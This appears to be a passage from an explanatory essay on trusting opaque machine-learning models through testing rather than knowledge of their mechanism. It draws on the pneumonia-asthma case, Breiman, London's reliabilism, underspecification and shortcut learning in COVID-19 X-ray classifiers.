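# Trusting machine-learning systems without knowing their mechanism, and correcting them by retraining on failures

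## Two meanings of "causal mechanism" in machine learning

Machine learning is a way of making computer programs by fitting them to examples instead of writing out their rules by hand. To make software that reads handwritten digits or estimates which hospital patients are in danger, a programmer collects many past cases with known answers and runs a procedure that adjusts a general-purpose formula until its outputs match those answers well. The fitted formula is called a model. Most modern models are opaque, which means people can observe their inputs and outputs but cannot follow the steps in between well enough to explain them.

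Engineers judge a machine-learning model mainly by its results on test cases, and when it fails they often retrain it on the failures. A common objection is that they can do both without knowing the causal mechanism. "Causal mechanism" here can mean either the causes that produce the outcome in the world, such as a disease and its treatment, or the computation inside the model that turns an input into an output.

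### Fitting and testing a model

Take a model that estimates whether a patient with pneumonia will die. Each training example pairs a description of one patient (age, temperature, blood tests, a yes or no for asthma) with what happened, written as 1 for death and 0 for survival. The model contains adjustable numbers, its parameters. In logistic regression, one of the simplest models of this kind, each feature of the patient has one parameter, a weight. The model multiplies every feature by its weight, adds up the products and a constant to get a risk score s, and converts the score into a probability:

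p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

A score of −2.2 gives a probability of about 0.10, and raising the score by one point, to −1.2, raises the probability to about 0.23. A neural network chains many such sums, with a simple non-linear step between them, and its individual weights usually have no meaning a person could name.

Fitting starts from more or less arbitrary parameters, so the early predictions are bad. A loss function puts a number on how bad. One choice is the squared error (y − p)², where y is the true outcome. If a patient died and the model gave a probability of 0.2, the loss is 0.64; at 0.9 it would have been 0.01. The fitting procedure averages the loss over the training examples, works out whether a small increase in each parameter would raise or lower that average, and moves each parameter a little in the direction that lowers it:

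new parameter = old parameter − step size × slope of the average loss

Then it does the same again, often many thousands of times.

The procedure does not need a reason why a feature goes with an outcome. If patients with some feature died less often in the records, a weight that lowers their estimated risk also lowers the loss, whether the feature protects people or merely accompanies something that does. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) gives an example from real pneumonia records. Its model assigned lower risk to patients for whom the hospital had no measurement of blood urea nitrogen, a sign of kidney trouble. Doctors probably do not order the test for people who look well, so the missing measurement accompanies lower risk without causing it.

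A low loss on the training examples proves little, because a flexible model can come close to memorising them. Developers therefore keep some examples out of training and measure the loss on those, which is called a held-out test. In *Statistical Modeling*, the statistician Leo Breiman (2001) describes an early case. In the 1970s the US Environmental Protection Agency wanted to forecast Los Angeles ozone levels 12 hours ahead. The project team had seven years of readings on more than 450 weather variables. They fitted regressions to the first five years and tested them on the last two. The false alarm rate was too high, and the project failed. The team could reject the model based on the test without finding out what was wrong inside it.

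The test estimates the generalisation error, which is the average loss on a new case from the same source as the training cases. Breiman states that the theory behind this makes one assumption, that the examples are independent draws from a single unknown distribution, meaning a fixed range of inputs and outcomes with fixed frequencies. A test score predicts performance on future cases to the extent that they come from the same distribution.

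### Knowing one mechanism without the other

The ozone project also shows that someone can understand one mechanism without understanding the other. Breiman could describe the origin of the ozone quite well: car exhaust rose, an inversion layer trapped it, and sunlight turned it into ozone two to three hours after the morning commute. Someone who fitted a neural network to the same readings today would still know that chemistry, but might have no idea how the network predicted the next day's ozone level.

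Conversely, people can understand the mechanism in a model without knowing the mechanism in the world. Caruana and his co-authors built their pneumonia model so that people could read it. Each feature has its own curve, and the model adds up the heights of the curves, plus a few terms for pairs of features. A doctor can see exactly what age or temperature contributes to the total. The curve for age jumps at 67 and again at 86, but Caruana and his colleagues could only guess why. Retirement and a change of health insurance might explain the jump at 67. The jump at 86 may occur because doctors treat the very old differently, or it may be an artefact of the fitting.

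Breiman warned that conclusions from a fitted model are "about the model's mechanism, and not about nature's mechanism". He was writing about simple models such as linear regression, which people can read but which may still describe the world wrongly.

### The pneumonia model and the asthma rule

The best-known illustration comes from the same pneumonia records, which Rich Caruana worked with in a mid-1990s project. To help clinicians decide whom to treat in hospital and whom at home, Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) compared eight methods in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*. They fitted each method to 9,847 patients and tested it on 4,352 others. Of the 14,199 patients, 1,542 (10.86%) died.

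Neural networks were the most accurate models the project could train. One of the competing methods produced explicit if-then rules, which were less accurate but easy to read, and among them was a rule that a history of asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia. Doctors regard asthma as a serious danger in pneumonia. When the team asked them about the rule, they nevertheless thought that it probably described a true pattern in the data, as Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, tells it. Asthmatics watch their breathing and seek help early, and hospitals tend to admit them at once, sometimes straight to intensive care. The treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. (The 2015 paper gives the intensive care as plain fact. Caruana's later account makes it the doctors' considered judgement, which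 seems the safer description.)

Two quantities are easy to confuse here:

- the chance that an asthmatic dies, given the care asthmatics received in the records;
- the chance that an asthmatic dies if the hospital sends them home.

The models estimated patients' chance of death given the care recorded for them, and may have done so accurately. But the admission decision depends on their chance of death if treated at home. A hospital that sent patients home because of a low estimate would withdraw the care that had made the estimate low.

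The held-out test could not have caught this. *The use of misclassification costs to learn rule based decision support models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) reports that the data came from patients admitted to 78 hospitals in 23 states between July 1987 and December 1988, so everyone in the test set had been hospitalized too. The informative cases would have been asthmatics who were sent home instead of being admitted, and the records included none. A larger test set from the same hospitals would also have lacked them.

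No patient was harmed, because the team decided against using the neural network. The claim that the network shared the flaw is an inference, though a strong one. Caruana and colleagues reason that if the rule learner had picked up the pattern, the more accurate networks surely had too. Logistic regression had also picked it up, but the team could correct that model by changing one weight.

The asthma problem alone did not rule out the network, because the team could think of several repairs, such as retraining without asthmatics or relabelling them as deaths. They worried about the patterns they had not seen. Perhaps pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, and the network therefore wrongly rated them as safe. Two decades later, the readable model gave this worry some support. It assigned lower risk to patients with chronic lung disease and to those with a history of chest pain,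 neither of which the original study had noticed, and Caruana later added heart disease. Early and aggressive care is the suspected cause in each case, but the researchers had not confirmed it.

Caruana also doubts that deleting the problematic columns from the data would help. He does not explain why in the 2017 account, but the earlier paper suggests a reason. Features overlap, so removing one changes what a retrained model learns from the others. Without the asthma column, wheezing or chronic lung disease could carry some of the same information.

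Whether the original model is wrong depends on its use. An insurer predicting how many patients will survive under ordinary care should want the asthma effect left in. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, calls the original model correct for actuarial work but says it needs repair before anyone bases treatment on it.

### Kinds of opacity

People call a model a black box for several reasons, and the remedies differ. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026) reviews the distinctions that philosophers and computer scientists have drawn.

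Complexity is the most familiar source of opacity. The computation has more relevant steps than a person can follow. A decision tree is a flowchart of yes-or-no questions, and a random forest combines the votes of a hundred such trees, which makes it considerably more accurate. Breiman, who specialised in both, gave trees an A+ for interpretability and forests an F, even though each tree in a forest is still readable on its own.

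A system can also be opaque because its owner keeps it secret. COMPAS, a program that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, is a black box because it is proprietary; its documentation indicates that it is simple enough to understand. Disclosure would remove this kind of opacity, but it would do little to explain a neural network whose weights are already public.

The remaining distinction is between not knowing how a model learns and not knowing what it has learned. The first means not knowing why these training examples, in this order, led to these parameters. The second means not knowing which features of the data drive the outputs. Someone can discover part of what a model has learned without knowing how it learned it. Anyone who suspected the asthma pattern could have run one patient's record through the pneumonia network twice, with the asthma entry switched on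 and then off, and compared the two estimates. But somebody would first have had to suspect asthma, among 46 features and all their combinations. Gim (2026) argues in *Explaining What Machine Learning Learns through Explainable AI* that many current explanation methods make the computation more visible but leave what the model has learned largely unresolved.

### Failures, shifts and retraining

A failure is an output that is unacceptable for a particular use. A low risk estimate for an asthmatic is a failure if a hospital uses it to decide on admission, but not if the insurer uses it in its accounts. Reliability is how often the system gives acceptable outputs under stated conditions of use, so it also can't be measured until someone states those conditions.

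A rare failure happens so seldom that a test of practical size will probably miss it. If the pneumonia model went badly wrong on one patient in 100,000, the 4,352 test patients would most likely not include such a case. An unexpected failure is a kind that nobody had listed or tested for, however often it occurs. The asthma pattern was unexpected but not rare, since asthma is a common illness.

A distribution shift is a change in the range of inputs a system receives or in how often each kind occurs. The pneumonia records covered only adults, so using the model in a children's ward would be a drastic shift. The asthma danger is subtler, because the same sort of patients would arrive with the same readings and only their subsequent care would change. Asthma would then be a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but not elsewhere.

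Retraining on failures means training a model further, or from scratch, on data that includes the cases it got wrong, paired with the wanted behaviour. If a hospital had sent asthmatics home based on the model's predictions, recorded the deaths, and retrained the model with those records added, the new model would probably have rated asthmatics as higher-risk. That correction would have depended on patients dying, and Caruana and colleagues note that it is usually unethical to vary patients' care merely to obtain better data. In other fields, failures do less harm, and a developer can gather thousands of them.

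### Breiman's two cultures

The dispute over whether this is good enough is older than today's neural networks. In 2001, Breiman divided statisticians into two cultures. Data modellers, by his estimate 98% of the profession, start by assuming a formula for the process that generates the data, such as a straight-line relation plus random noise. They estimate its coefficients, check the fit, and interpret the coefficients as information about nature. Algorithmic modellers treat nature's process as unknown and look for any function that predicts well on new cases. Breiman sided with the algorithmic modellers, but he acknowledged that the statistician then faces two black boxes and that "ours seems only slightly less inscrutable than nature's".

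Breiman also thought that focusing on prediction was the better approach for people who do care about causes. He argued that a model that predicts barely better than guessing is a poor guide to what matters in the data. One of his examples was a set of 155 hepatitis patients, 32 of whom died, so predicting that everyone survives gives an error rate of 20.6%. Logistic regression reduced the error only to 17.4%, while a random forest reduced it to 12.3% and identified two important variables that the regression had missed.

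The pneumonia records complicate this but don't refute it. The accurate models did capture the process that generated the data, but that process included doctors' decisions, which the models' users were proposing to change.

Few people now belong wholly to either camp, and *Statistical Modeling: Returning to its roots*, a later commentary on Breiman, calls the boundary very blurry, but the underlying disagreement remains. Doboszewski and Elder hold that scientists can establish the reliability of an opaque method without inspecting its internals, as long as the surrounding work provides independent checks. Gim holds that strong forms of trust based on explanation require access to what the model has learned, and that predictive reliability alone does not provide this access.

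Anyone deciding whether to use such a system faces two questions. When does a record of good test results justify relying on a model whose mechanism nobody knows? If that model then fails, when does retraining it on the failures restore that justification?

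## The argument that tested reliability is enough

People rely on plenty of things they cannot explain, and some philosophers and computer scientists think machine-learning models are no exception. Their argument runs as follows:

1. What justifies relying on a tool is that it works.
2. Testing can establish whether it works.
3. Accounts of mechanism are often missing or wrong, even in successful practice.
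4. Therefore, nobody needs to know a tool's mechanism in order to rely on it.

The first two premises would be enough to establish the conclusion if everyone accepted them. The third, that some fields already rely on tested reliability, is meant for people who find the conclusion too convenient.

Medicine is the usual example. In a 2019 essay, the philosopher Alex John London argued against commentators who wanted doctors to use models they could understand, even if those models were less accurate. London objected that a less accurate model misses more disease. Unless its defenders can show a benefit that makes up for this, he wrote, "a blanket preference for simpler models is simply a lethal prejudice". *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023) instead applies the phrase "lethal prejudice" to the preference for accuracy.

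### Relying on a track record

London cites Aristotle, who observed that people with experience but no theory often get better results than people who know only theory. The modern version is process reliabilism, the view that people have good grounds for a belief if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. For example, someone who sees a bus coming can reasonably believe it is there without knowing how eyes work.

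Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma extended this view to AI in 2021 under the name computational reliabilism. In the passage quoted by Doboszewski and Elder, Durán and Jongsma base researchers' trust on the algorithm being a reliable process that yields "most of the time, trustworthy results".

Saying that a model is right most of the time means little without specifying which cases are counted. A model might be right about 95% of all patients but only 60% of children, so a doctor treating a child needs the figure for children. Philosophers call this the generality problem. *Trust in AI* (Shen, 2022) deals with it by asking users to write a "trust contract" that states the range of inputs, the tasks, and what counts as success. Trust is then an estimate of how likely the model is to fulfil that contract, given the evidence so far. The same model may deserve trust for sorting scans by urgency but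 not for ruling out cancer.

Shen points out that doctors use electrocardiogram machines without knowing how they work, and that patients with a new pacemaker check their pulse by hand at first and gradually come to trust the device. These examples are weaker than they look. They show that users can rely on a device without understanding its mechanism, but the engineers who designed a pacemaker can explain how it works, and nobody can do that for an opaque model. Drugs of unknown mechanism are a closer comparison.

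Shen also cites Maya Krishnan's 2020 paper "Against Interpretability" for the view that black boxes can be useful and deserve trust, and for the complaint that researchers do not agree on what "interpretable" means. London makes the same complaint. Opaque models often count as interpretable if all that is required is that somebody can construct a plausible rationale for the output afterwards. Requiring that a person be able to step through the whole calculation would rule out large linear models and most human decisions.

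### Experts who give reasons

Patients expect more from a doctor than a good record. The Prindle Institute for Ethics (2020) asks readers to imagine a doctor who tells them they have cancer but gives no reasons for the diagnosis when asked. *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (2025), an essay first published in 2019, accepts London's comparison with drugs as far as curing people is concerned, but adds that medicine also involves relations between persons. A patient whose doctor relies on a black box may get no answer to important questions about their treatment.

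Reliabilists can accept that this is a real loss, but it doesn't make the diagnosis any less likely to be correct. The reasons people give can also be wrong. Hatherley and colleagues quote John Zerilli and others, who note that people are frequently mistaken about their own motives and good at inventing rationalisations. London adds that doctors constantly adjust treatment for patients who differ from those in the trials, using judgement that other people cannot inspect. In the University of Toronto's *A recipe to save lives*, the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton gives the example of a written number, which both people and neural networks can read without being able to explain how.

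The lack of reasons is a bigger problem when the doctor and the system disagree. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) uses the term "reconciliation problem" for the worry that a doctor who cannot follow the system's reasoning has no rational way to settle the disagreement.

That is too strong, because track records do give some guidance. Suppose the diagnosis is a plain yes or no, the system is right 95% of the time, the doctor is right 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. They disagree when exactly one of them is wrong:

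- system right, doctor wrong: 0.95 × 0.10 = 9.5% of cases;
- system wrong, doctor right: 0.05 × 0.90 = 4.5% of cases.

When the doctor and the system disagree, the system is right 9.5 times out of 14, or about 68% of the time. On these figures alone, the doctor should usually defer to it.

But she may have noticed something the system had no access to, such as a recent injury that would explain a shadow on the scan. If the system gave reasons, she could check whether the injury undermined them. Without reasons, she has only its average reliability to go on. A reliabilist would reply that the hospital can keep a record of who turned out to be right in similar disagreements and use that instead. Such a record would help with common kinds of disagreement, but not much with a kind that has come up only twice.

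Shared background matters for a similar reason. A doctor who asks a colleague for a second opinion knows roughly how that colleague trained, what he can see, and what sort of mistake he might make, so she can use a short record to predict how he will do on new cases. She knows much less about how a model will behave outside the cases on record, so its record has to be longer and more varied. Reliabilists can accept this, and would conclude that models need more testing than colleagues do.

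Testing does less to settle who is accountable for a mistake, because a system's opacity affects this even if it has no effect on how often mistakes happen. Yoon, Torrance and Scheinerman (2021), in *Machine learning in medicine*, imagine a well-validated system that mistakes COVID-19 for a cold, so that a patient who needed ventilation goes home. The doctor is partly to blame if she could see that the system's reasoning was faulty and followed it anyway. If she had no way of seeing this, more of the responsibility falls on the developers and the people who validated the system.

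Courts have found this difficult even with ordinary software. Yoon and colleagues describe a 2018 case about a doctor who followed a decision-support program and gave a young woman a contraindicated prescription for two weight-loss drugs, and she died. A medical expert blamed the doctor, but the court initially ruled in favour of the doctor and the software company because it decided that the expert didn't know enough about programming. An appeals court later overturned that ruling.

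Shen responds by separating trust in a tool from trust in the people who deploy it. A patient might accept that a system is accurate and still distrust the company that sells it. Neither testing the system nor explaining its internals would settle whether the company deserves trust. The law can still hold people responsible for approving a system on poor evidence or for using it outside its tested purpose. This seems right, but it means that a good record justifies believing a system's output more easily than it justifies a hospital's decision to adopt the system.

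### What the tests have to measure

Shen comes close to proving that testing is sufficient. The paper ranks people's access to a model by level. At one level, they can run the model on any input whenever they like but cannot see inside it. At the next, they can also see inside. Since a trust contract concerns only the model's behaviour, anyone who can run the model on the data named in the contract can measure whether it succeeds without looking inside.

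Shen also argues that inspecting a model's internals is usually not enough, because people cannot predict what a complex model will do by reading it, just as programmers have to run their software as well as read the code. This argument leads to the paper's headline claim that black-box interaction is both necessary and sufficient for trust. In the body of the paper, Shen is more cautious about "necessary" and allows that reading a simple model may be enough if the contract is also simple.

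"Sufficient" also needs a qualification, because judging a model's outputs requires knowing the right answers. Running the pneumonia network on thousands of asthmatics would not have shown how those patients would have fared at home. Shen does say that users who lack data from the contract's own setting have to infer the model's behaviour from other evidence, and that seeing inside the model can help.

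Testing a system from outside can be laborious, even where the right answers exist. Yoon and colleagues cite Ziad Obermeyer and others, who discovered that a proprietary health-insurance algorithm was biased against Black Americans. Without access to its inner workings, they needed large, detailed data sets and some ingenuity. Yoon and colleagues think access to the algorithm's reasoning would have made the work appreciably easier.

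London, for his part, does not ask anyone to trust a model because of a single held-out score. In exchange for dropping the demand for explanations, he wants a great deal of validation:

- Regulators should restrict each system to the specific tasks for which someone has established its accuracy, much as a drug has approved uses.
- Developers should test it on several data sets that reflect the variety of real settings, and look for the conditions under which its accuracy breaks down.
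- Before hospitals adopt it, researchers should compare it with existing care in prospective trials, which follow new patients forward in time and measure outcomes that matter to them.
- After adoption, hospitals should keep auditing it, because clinical practice changes.

In London's view, the asthma case shows the need for this sort of validation, not for interpretability, although the team noticed the problem through a readable rule. US lawmakers have sometimes accepted interpretability in place of testing. According to Yoon and colleagues, a 2016 provision exempted much decision-support software from the testing that medical devices undergo, provided that health professionals could independently review the basis for its recommendations.

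London's list also shows that the comparison with drugs assumes a lot. In a randomised drug trial, researchers assign people at random to receive either the drug or a placebo or the usual treatment. The groups are then alike on average in every other respect, so if clearly fewer people die in the group that received the drug, the drug is probably the reason. Researchers can do without knowing the mechanism because they want to know what happens when doctors give people the drug, and the trial measures that directly. A held-out test instead measures whether a model's outputs match answers already on file.

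A drug trial also tests a fixed substance. Next year's aspirin will contain the same molecule as this year's, but a developer may retrain a model next month. The retrained model may behave differently, and it has no track record of its own. Anyone who argues from a model's reliability therefore has to specify which version was tested.

Reliabilists reply that people can run proper trials of models too. Researchers can randomly choose which patients' doctors see the model's output, keep the model fixed during the trial, and repeat the important tests whenever a developer changes it. London's proposals are similar. This reply successfully defends the argument but narrows it to models that have passed such trials. A model that has only been shown to be accurate on old records has not yet passed the kind of test that made it reasonable to prescribe aspirin.

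Researchers in some fields cannot run such trials. Doboszewski and Elder consider the Event Horizon Telescope, a network of radio telescopes that produces images of black holes, which nobody can visit to check the images. They set four conditions for trusting an opaque method. Its training data should cover a wide range of physically reasonable possibilities. Researchers should keep track of biases their own choices may have introduced. They should first test the method in a domain that other methods have already explored. When they use it beyond that domain, the method's results should agree with independent methods or evidence.

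One of their examples shows why they are so cautious. Cosmologists trained a model on about a million galaxies from 2,000 simulated universes. It could estimate a universe's overall matter density to within about 10% from the properties of a single galaxy. But a model trained on galaxies from one family of simulations failed on galaxies from another, and the researchers could not easily tell why because the model was opaque.

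Doboszewski and Elder say they would regard a detection claim based mainly on machine learning as rather unreliable unless there were independent evidence or an argument for the method's reliability. This makes their reliabilism quite conservative. The opaque method is most useful for doing quickly what slower methods could also do, and it gets part of its credibility from those methods, some of which scientists understand. They allow that several opaque methods might support one another, but only if researchers can show that the methods are independent.

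### When the less accurate system helps more

Hatherley and colleagues' main objection to London is that even a correct prediction helps a patient only if somebody acts on it. They cite the philosopher Thomas Grote, who argues that more accurate diagnosis does not by itself show that patients will fare better, and they add that evidence of such benefits was lacking even for the most accurate systems.

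Some invented numbers show how accuracy and benefit can come apart. Suppose doctors at a hospital overlook 100 tumours a year. An opaque system would flag 60 of them and a readable one only 50. If doctors act on half of the opaque system's correct warnings, they catch 30 of the tumours. If they act on four-fifths of the readable system's correct warnings, because they can see what prompted them, they catch 40. The less accurate system has saved more patients. (A full comparison would also count false alarms, which doctors may find easier to dismiss if they can see the reasons for them.)

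Research on "algorithm aversion", people's tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even when following it would give better results, suggests that this could happen in practice. Hatherley and colleagues report that the tendency is most common among users who are experts in the field, who have seen the system make a mistake, or who find it opaque, and doctors may well fit all three descriptions. Hatherley and colleagues also describe interviews in which some clinicians said that a system for highlighting suspicious regions of an image didn't have to be very accurate, since the pathologist would examine those regions anyway.

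Hatherley and colleagues argue that a less accurate, interpretable system could produce better outcomes for patients, but they do not report a trial in which one did. They conclude only that a blanket preference for accuracy is unjustified, and they accept that black boxes might bring medicine substantial benefits.

A reliabilist can reply that we should test the doctor and the system together. If patients do better with the readable system, it is the more reliable tool for the purpose, and a trial will show this without anyone deciding whether understanding is valuable in itself. This reply seems correct to me only as a defense of the premise about testing. A reliabilist who makes it has to give up the idea that a more accurate model is automatically the better choice.

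Accuracy and interpretability may also conflict less than London assumed. Hatherley and colleagues cite the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who calls the trade-off between them a myth, particularly for structured data with meaningful features, such as medical records. She would keep black boxes out of high-stakes decisions unless developers have shown that no interpretable model can match their accuracy. That rule is compatible with London's warning because it never requires patients to accept a less accurate model.

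### Medicine without mechanisms

London supports the third premise with examples from the history of treatment. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, and why it works is still uncertain. Hatherley and colleagues collect more examples from other writers, including penicillin, paracetamol and electroconvulsive therapy for severe depression.

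London thinks wrong explanations have done more harm than missing ones. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy, the removal of the whole breast and much of the surrounding tissue, because they believed removing more tissue made the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that this theory was false. Many people also expected large doses of vitamins to prevent disease. In one trial, researchers gave beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer, but stopped early because more of them were developing cancer and dying than in the comparison group.

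Most new drugs have a plausible mechanism behind them, yet London notes that roughly nine in ten of those that enter development never win approval. This is good evidence that a plausible mechanism cannot replace a test. It also suggests that aspirin and lithium are unusual in having survived both testing and long use. People trust them for that reason, so their example gives little reason to trust a model that has been through neither.

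London limits his argument to fields where causal knowledge is patchy, and he thinks medicine is one of them. Structural engineers, by contrast, know the relevant causes well enough to calculate whether a bridge will stand, and they can explain their decisions and use the same knowledge to improve the design. The third premise would therefore be much weaker for a model that predicts bridge failures.

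### Alchemy and the steam engine

Machine-learning researchers had a similar argument about their own field in December 2017, at NIPS, one of its main conferences. Ali Rahimi of Google, accepting an award for earlier work, said machine learning had become alchemy. As Synced's *LeCun vs Rahimi* (2017) reports, he granted that alchemists had real achievements, including metallurgy, glass-making and some medications, but they also believed they could turn base metals into gold. Rahimi worried that researchers were building systems for healthcare and public debate without understanding why their methods worked. He wanted such systems to rest on "verifiable, rigorous, thorough knowledge".

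Yann LeCun, then director of AI research at Facebook, replied the next day in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, calling the comparison insulting and wrong. He argued that engineers have almost always built things before anyone had the theory, as the telescope came before optics, the steam engine before thermodynamics, and the airplane before aerodynamics. He also blamed the insistence on theory for researchers' neglect of neural networks for more than ten years. He said they had neglected the networks because there was no mathematical guarantee that training would succeed, even though the networks often worked well in practice.

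LeCun and Rahimi disagreed less than their language suggested. LeCun agreed that understanding is good and invited Rahimi to work on the theory. Rahimi answered that by rigour he meant "simple experiments, simple theorems". LeCun doubted that simple theorems about neural networks would always be available, and compared the problem to the motion of three bodies under gravity, for which physicists have no general formula.

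LeCun's examples support a narrower claim than users of opaque models need. James Watt had no thermodynamics to work from, but he could take his engine apart, and he knew what each part was for. Someone with an opaque model lacks a general theory and also cannot say what the model's parts do. The history of engineering shows that people can make progress without theory, which is a good reason to continue the research. But for a hospital deciding whether to rely on a particular model today, that model's record matters more than LeCun's historical examples.

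The same conference held a debate on whether interpretability is necessary for machine learning (NeurIPS, *Debate with Yann LeCunn, Patrice Simard, and Rich Caruana*, 2017). It took place at a symposium on 7 December whose organisers included Caruana and Simard (Wilson, Yosinski and colleagues, *Interpretable Machine Learning*, 2017). LeCun argued that interpretability is not necessary. By one viewer's account, he compared models to drugs, which go through staged trials, and mentioned aspirin; Caruana answered with the pneumonia case and argued that people can find faults in the testing itself only if they can interpret the results. LeCun conceded that testers have to be careful.

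Caruana's reply identifies the weak point of the second premise. Careful testers can check for every problem they think of, but they also need a way to discover the ones they missed. They can read the model, run trials in new settings, or audit it after adoption. Trials and audits also work on models that nobody can read, but they may reveal a problem only after it has affected patients.

### The surgeon with the higher cure rate

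In a thought experiment attributed to Hinton, a cancer patient must choose between an AI surgeon that cannot explain how it works and a human surgeon who can, and the AI has the higher cure rate. If the rates are 90% and 80%, about ten of every 100 patients who choose the human for the sake of the explanation will miss a cure they would otherwise have had. Many people would choose the AI and would object to a law that stopped them. Hatherley and colleagues mention a study in which members of citizens' juries were less inclined to put interpretability before accuracy in healthcare than in other settings.

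If the figures are sound, the argument for the AI is very strong. A patient may care about who will answer for a failed operation, but ten lives in a hundred is a lot to lose for that. The objection that doctors ignore good advice does not apply, since a cure rate already measures what happens to patients.

Such figures are hard to get. Suppose the human surgeon cures 95% of easy cases and 75% of hard ones, while the AI cures 92% and 72%. The human is better at both. But if three-quarters of the human's patients are hard cases and only a tenth of the AI's are, the overall cure rates are 80% for the human and 90% for the AI. A patient who went by the overall rates would choose the worse surgeon. Randomly assigning patients to the two surgeons would expose the mistake, but an explanation from either surgeon probably would not. This problem therefore calls for a better test rather than an account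 of the mechanism.

An unusual patient has a better reason to want the explanation. Someone with a rare blood disorder can ask the human surgeon whether it changes the plan, and the answer may affect her chance of survival. She can learn only how often the AI cured patients in the trial, few or none of whom had her disorder. The more that two systems with the same cure rate can differ in how they treat patients like her, the more she should worry.

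## The argument that equal test scores can hide different mechanisms

Many different computations can produce the same behaviour on the cases in a test but different behaviour on other cases. The patient with the rare blood disorder therefore cannot learn from a cure rate which computation the hospital's system performs.

People who make this argument accept that a good score is evidence, but argue that it doesn't establish which computation produced the score. They think this matters wherever the system will be used on cases unlike those in the test.

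### How the same data can fit different models

A small invented example shows how the problem arises. Suppose a logistic regression estimates from a chest X-ray whether a patient has a certain lung disease, using two yes-or-no features. One is a cloudy patch in the lung, which the disease causes. The other is a letter R of a particular design, which technicians at one hospital place in the picture to mark the patient's right side. All the sick patients in the training data come from that hospital and all the healthy ones from another, so every sick patient has both the patch and the letter, and every healthy patient has neither. The model computes the score

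s = −2 + (weight of patch × patch) + (weight of letter × letter)

and converts it into a probability as before. Any two weights that add up to 4 give exactly the same predictions on these data:

| Weight of patch | Weight of letter | Sick patient in the data | Healthy patient in the data | Sick patient without the letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
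| 0 | 4 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

All three models would get the same score on a held-out test with more patients from the same two hospitals, because their predictions differ only for sick patients from elsewhere.

Because the two features are equal for every patient, the fitting procedure always changes both weights by the same amount and doesn't favour the patch. The difference between the weights therefore stays at its arbitrary starting value, so how much the finished model depends on the letter is a matter of chance.

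Real features rarely coincide this perfectly, and varied data usually narrow the choice. But the problem also occurs in ordinary statistics. Breiman called it the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. There are about 140,000 ways to choose five variables out of 30 for a regression, and Breiman noted that many of the resulting equations usually fit within 1% of the best one. These equations use different sets of variables, so they lead to different conclusions about which variables matter.

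### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, argued that underspecification is a major reason why models that did well in tests fail in use. A pipeline, the whole procedure by which a developer trains and validates a model, is underspecified if it can return many distinct models that do equally well on held-out data. Developers tend to treat such models as interchangeable, and D'Amour and colleagues tested whether they are.

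In one experiment, researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a widely used image-recognition network, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The copies differed only in the random seed, a number that fixes the chance elements of training, such as the starting weights. On ordinary held-out photographs, the copies had almost the same accuracy, with an average of 75.9% and a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. The researchers then ran a stress test, which uses inputs that differ from the training data in some chosen way. On pixelated versions of the photographs, average accuracy was 19.7% and the standard deviation was 2.4 points.

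All 50 networks did badly on pixelated images, which is an ordinary effect of distribution shift. Underspecification is a separate problem, and it showed in the spread between networks, which was 24 times as wide on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. A developer who picked one of the 50 by its ordinary test score would have had little idea how it would behave on pixelated images.

The experiment shows that hidden differences exist, but not that they would matter in a given use, since few people need a network that recognises pixelated photographs. D'Amour and colleagues therefore recommend stress tests for each application. In a passage that Datanami (2020) quotes, they explain that a model that predicts medical risk may have to work across different periods, populations or ways of running a hospital, depending on where and why people use it. The networks in the experiment are also small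 and old by present standards, and the spread may be wider or narrower in current models. The reasoning applies to any model that developers choose by its score on held-out data.

Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, acknowledge the argument that extensive testing makes it less important to understand a system. They object that it is unclear how to judge when there is enough evidence and when it is diverse enough. For example, a hospital has no clear way to count how future patients might differ from its test patients, although it can easily count the test patients themselves.

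### Shortcuts in COVID-19 X-rays

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several teams reported that their neural networks could detect the disease in chest X-rays with high accuracy. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained networks in the same way and tested them on images from other hospitals.

The usual training data made shortcuts very easy to learn. The 408 images of COVID-19 patients came from figures in scientific publications and from websites, while the 112,120 images without the disease came from a single US hospital. Any consistent difference between these sources, medical or not, distinguished the images with COVID-19 from those without it. DeGrave and colleagues also assembled a second collection that seemed less likely to allow shortcuts, because all its images, with and without COVID-19, came from the region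 of Valencia in Spain and were published by one research team.

DeGrave and colleagues trained networks on each collection and tested them on both. They measured performance by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a network scores a randomly chosen image of a COVID-19 patient higher than a randomly chosen image without the disease. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. For networks trained on one collection, the average AUC fell from 0.995 on held-out images from that collection to 0.70 on images from the other. For networks trained on the other collection, it fell from 0.992 to 0.76. The networks therefore lost roughly 60% and 47% of their advantage over guessing.

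The networks' complexity probably did not cause the drop, since a simpler network and a logistic regression did no better. A change in the task could also have caused it, because patients whose X-rays appear in publications are more likely to have visible signs of the disease than patients with a positive laboratory test. But the gap remained when DeGrave and colleagues counted Spanish images as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

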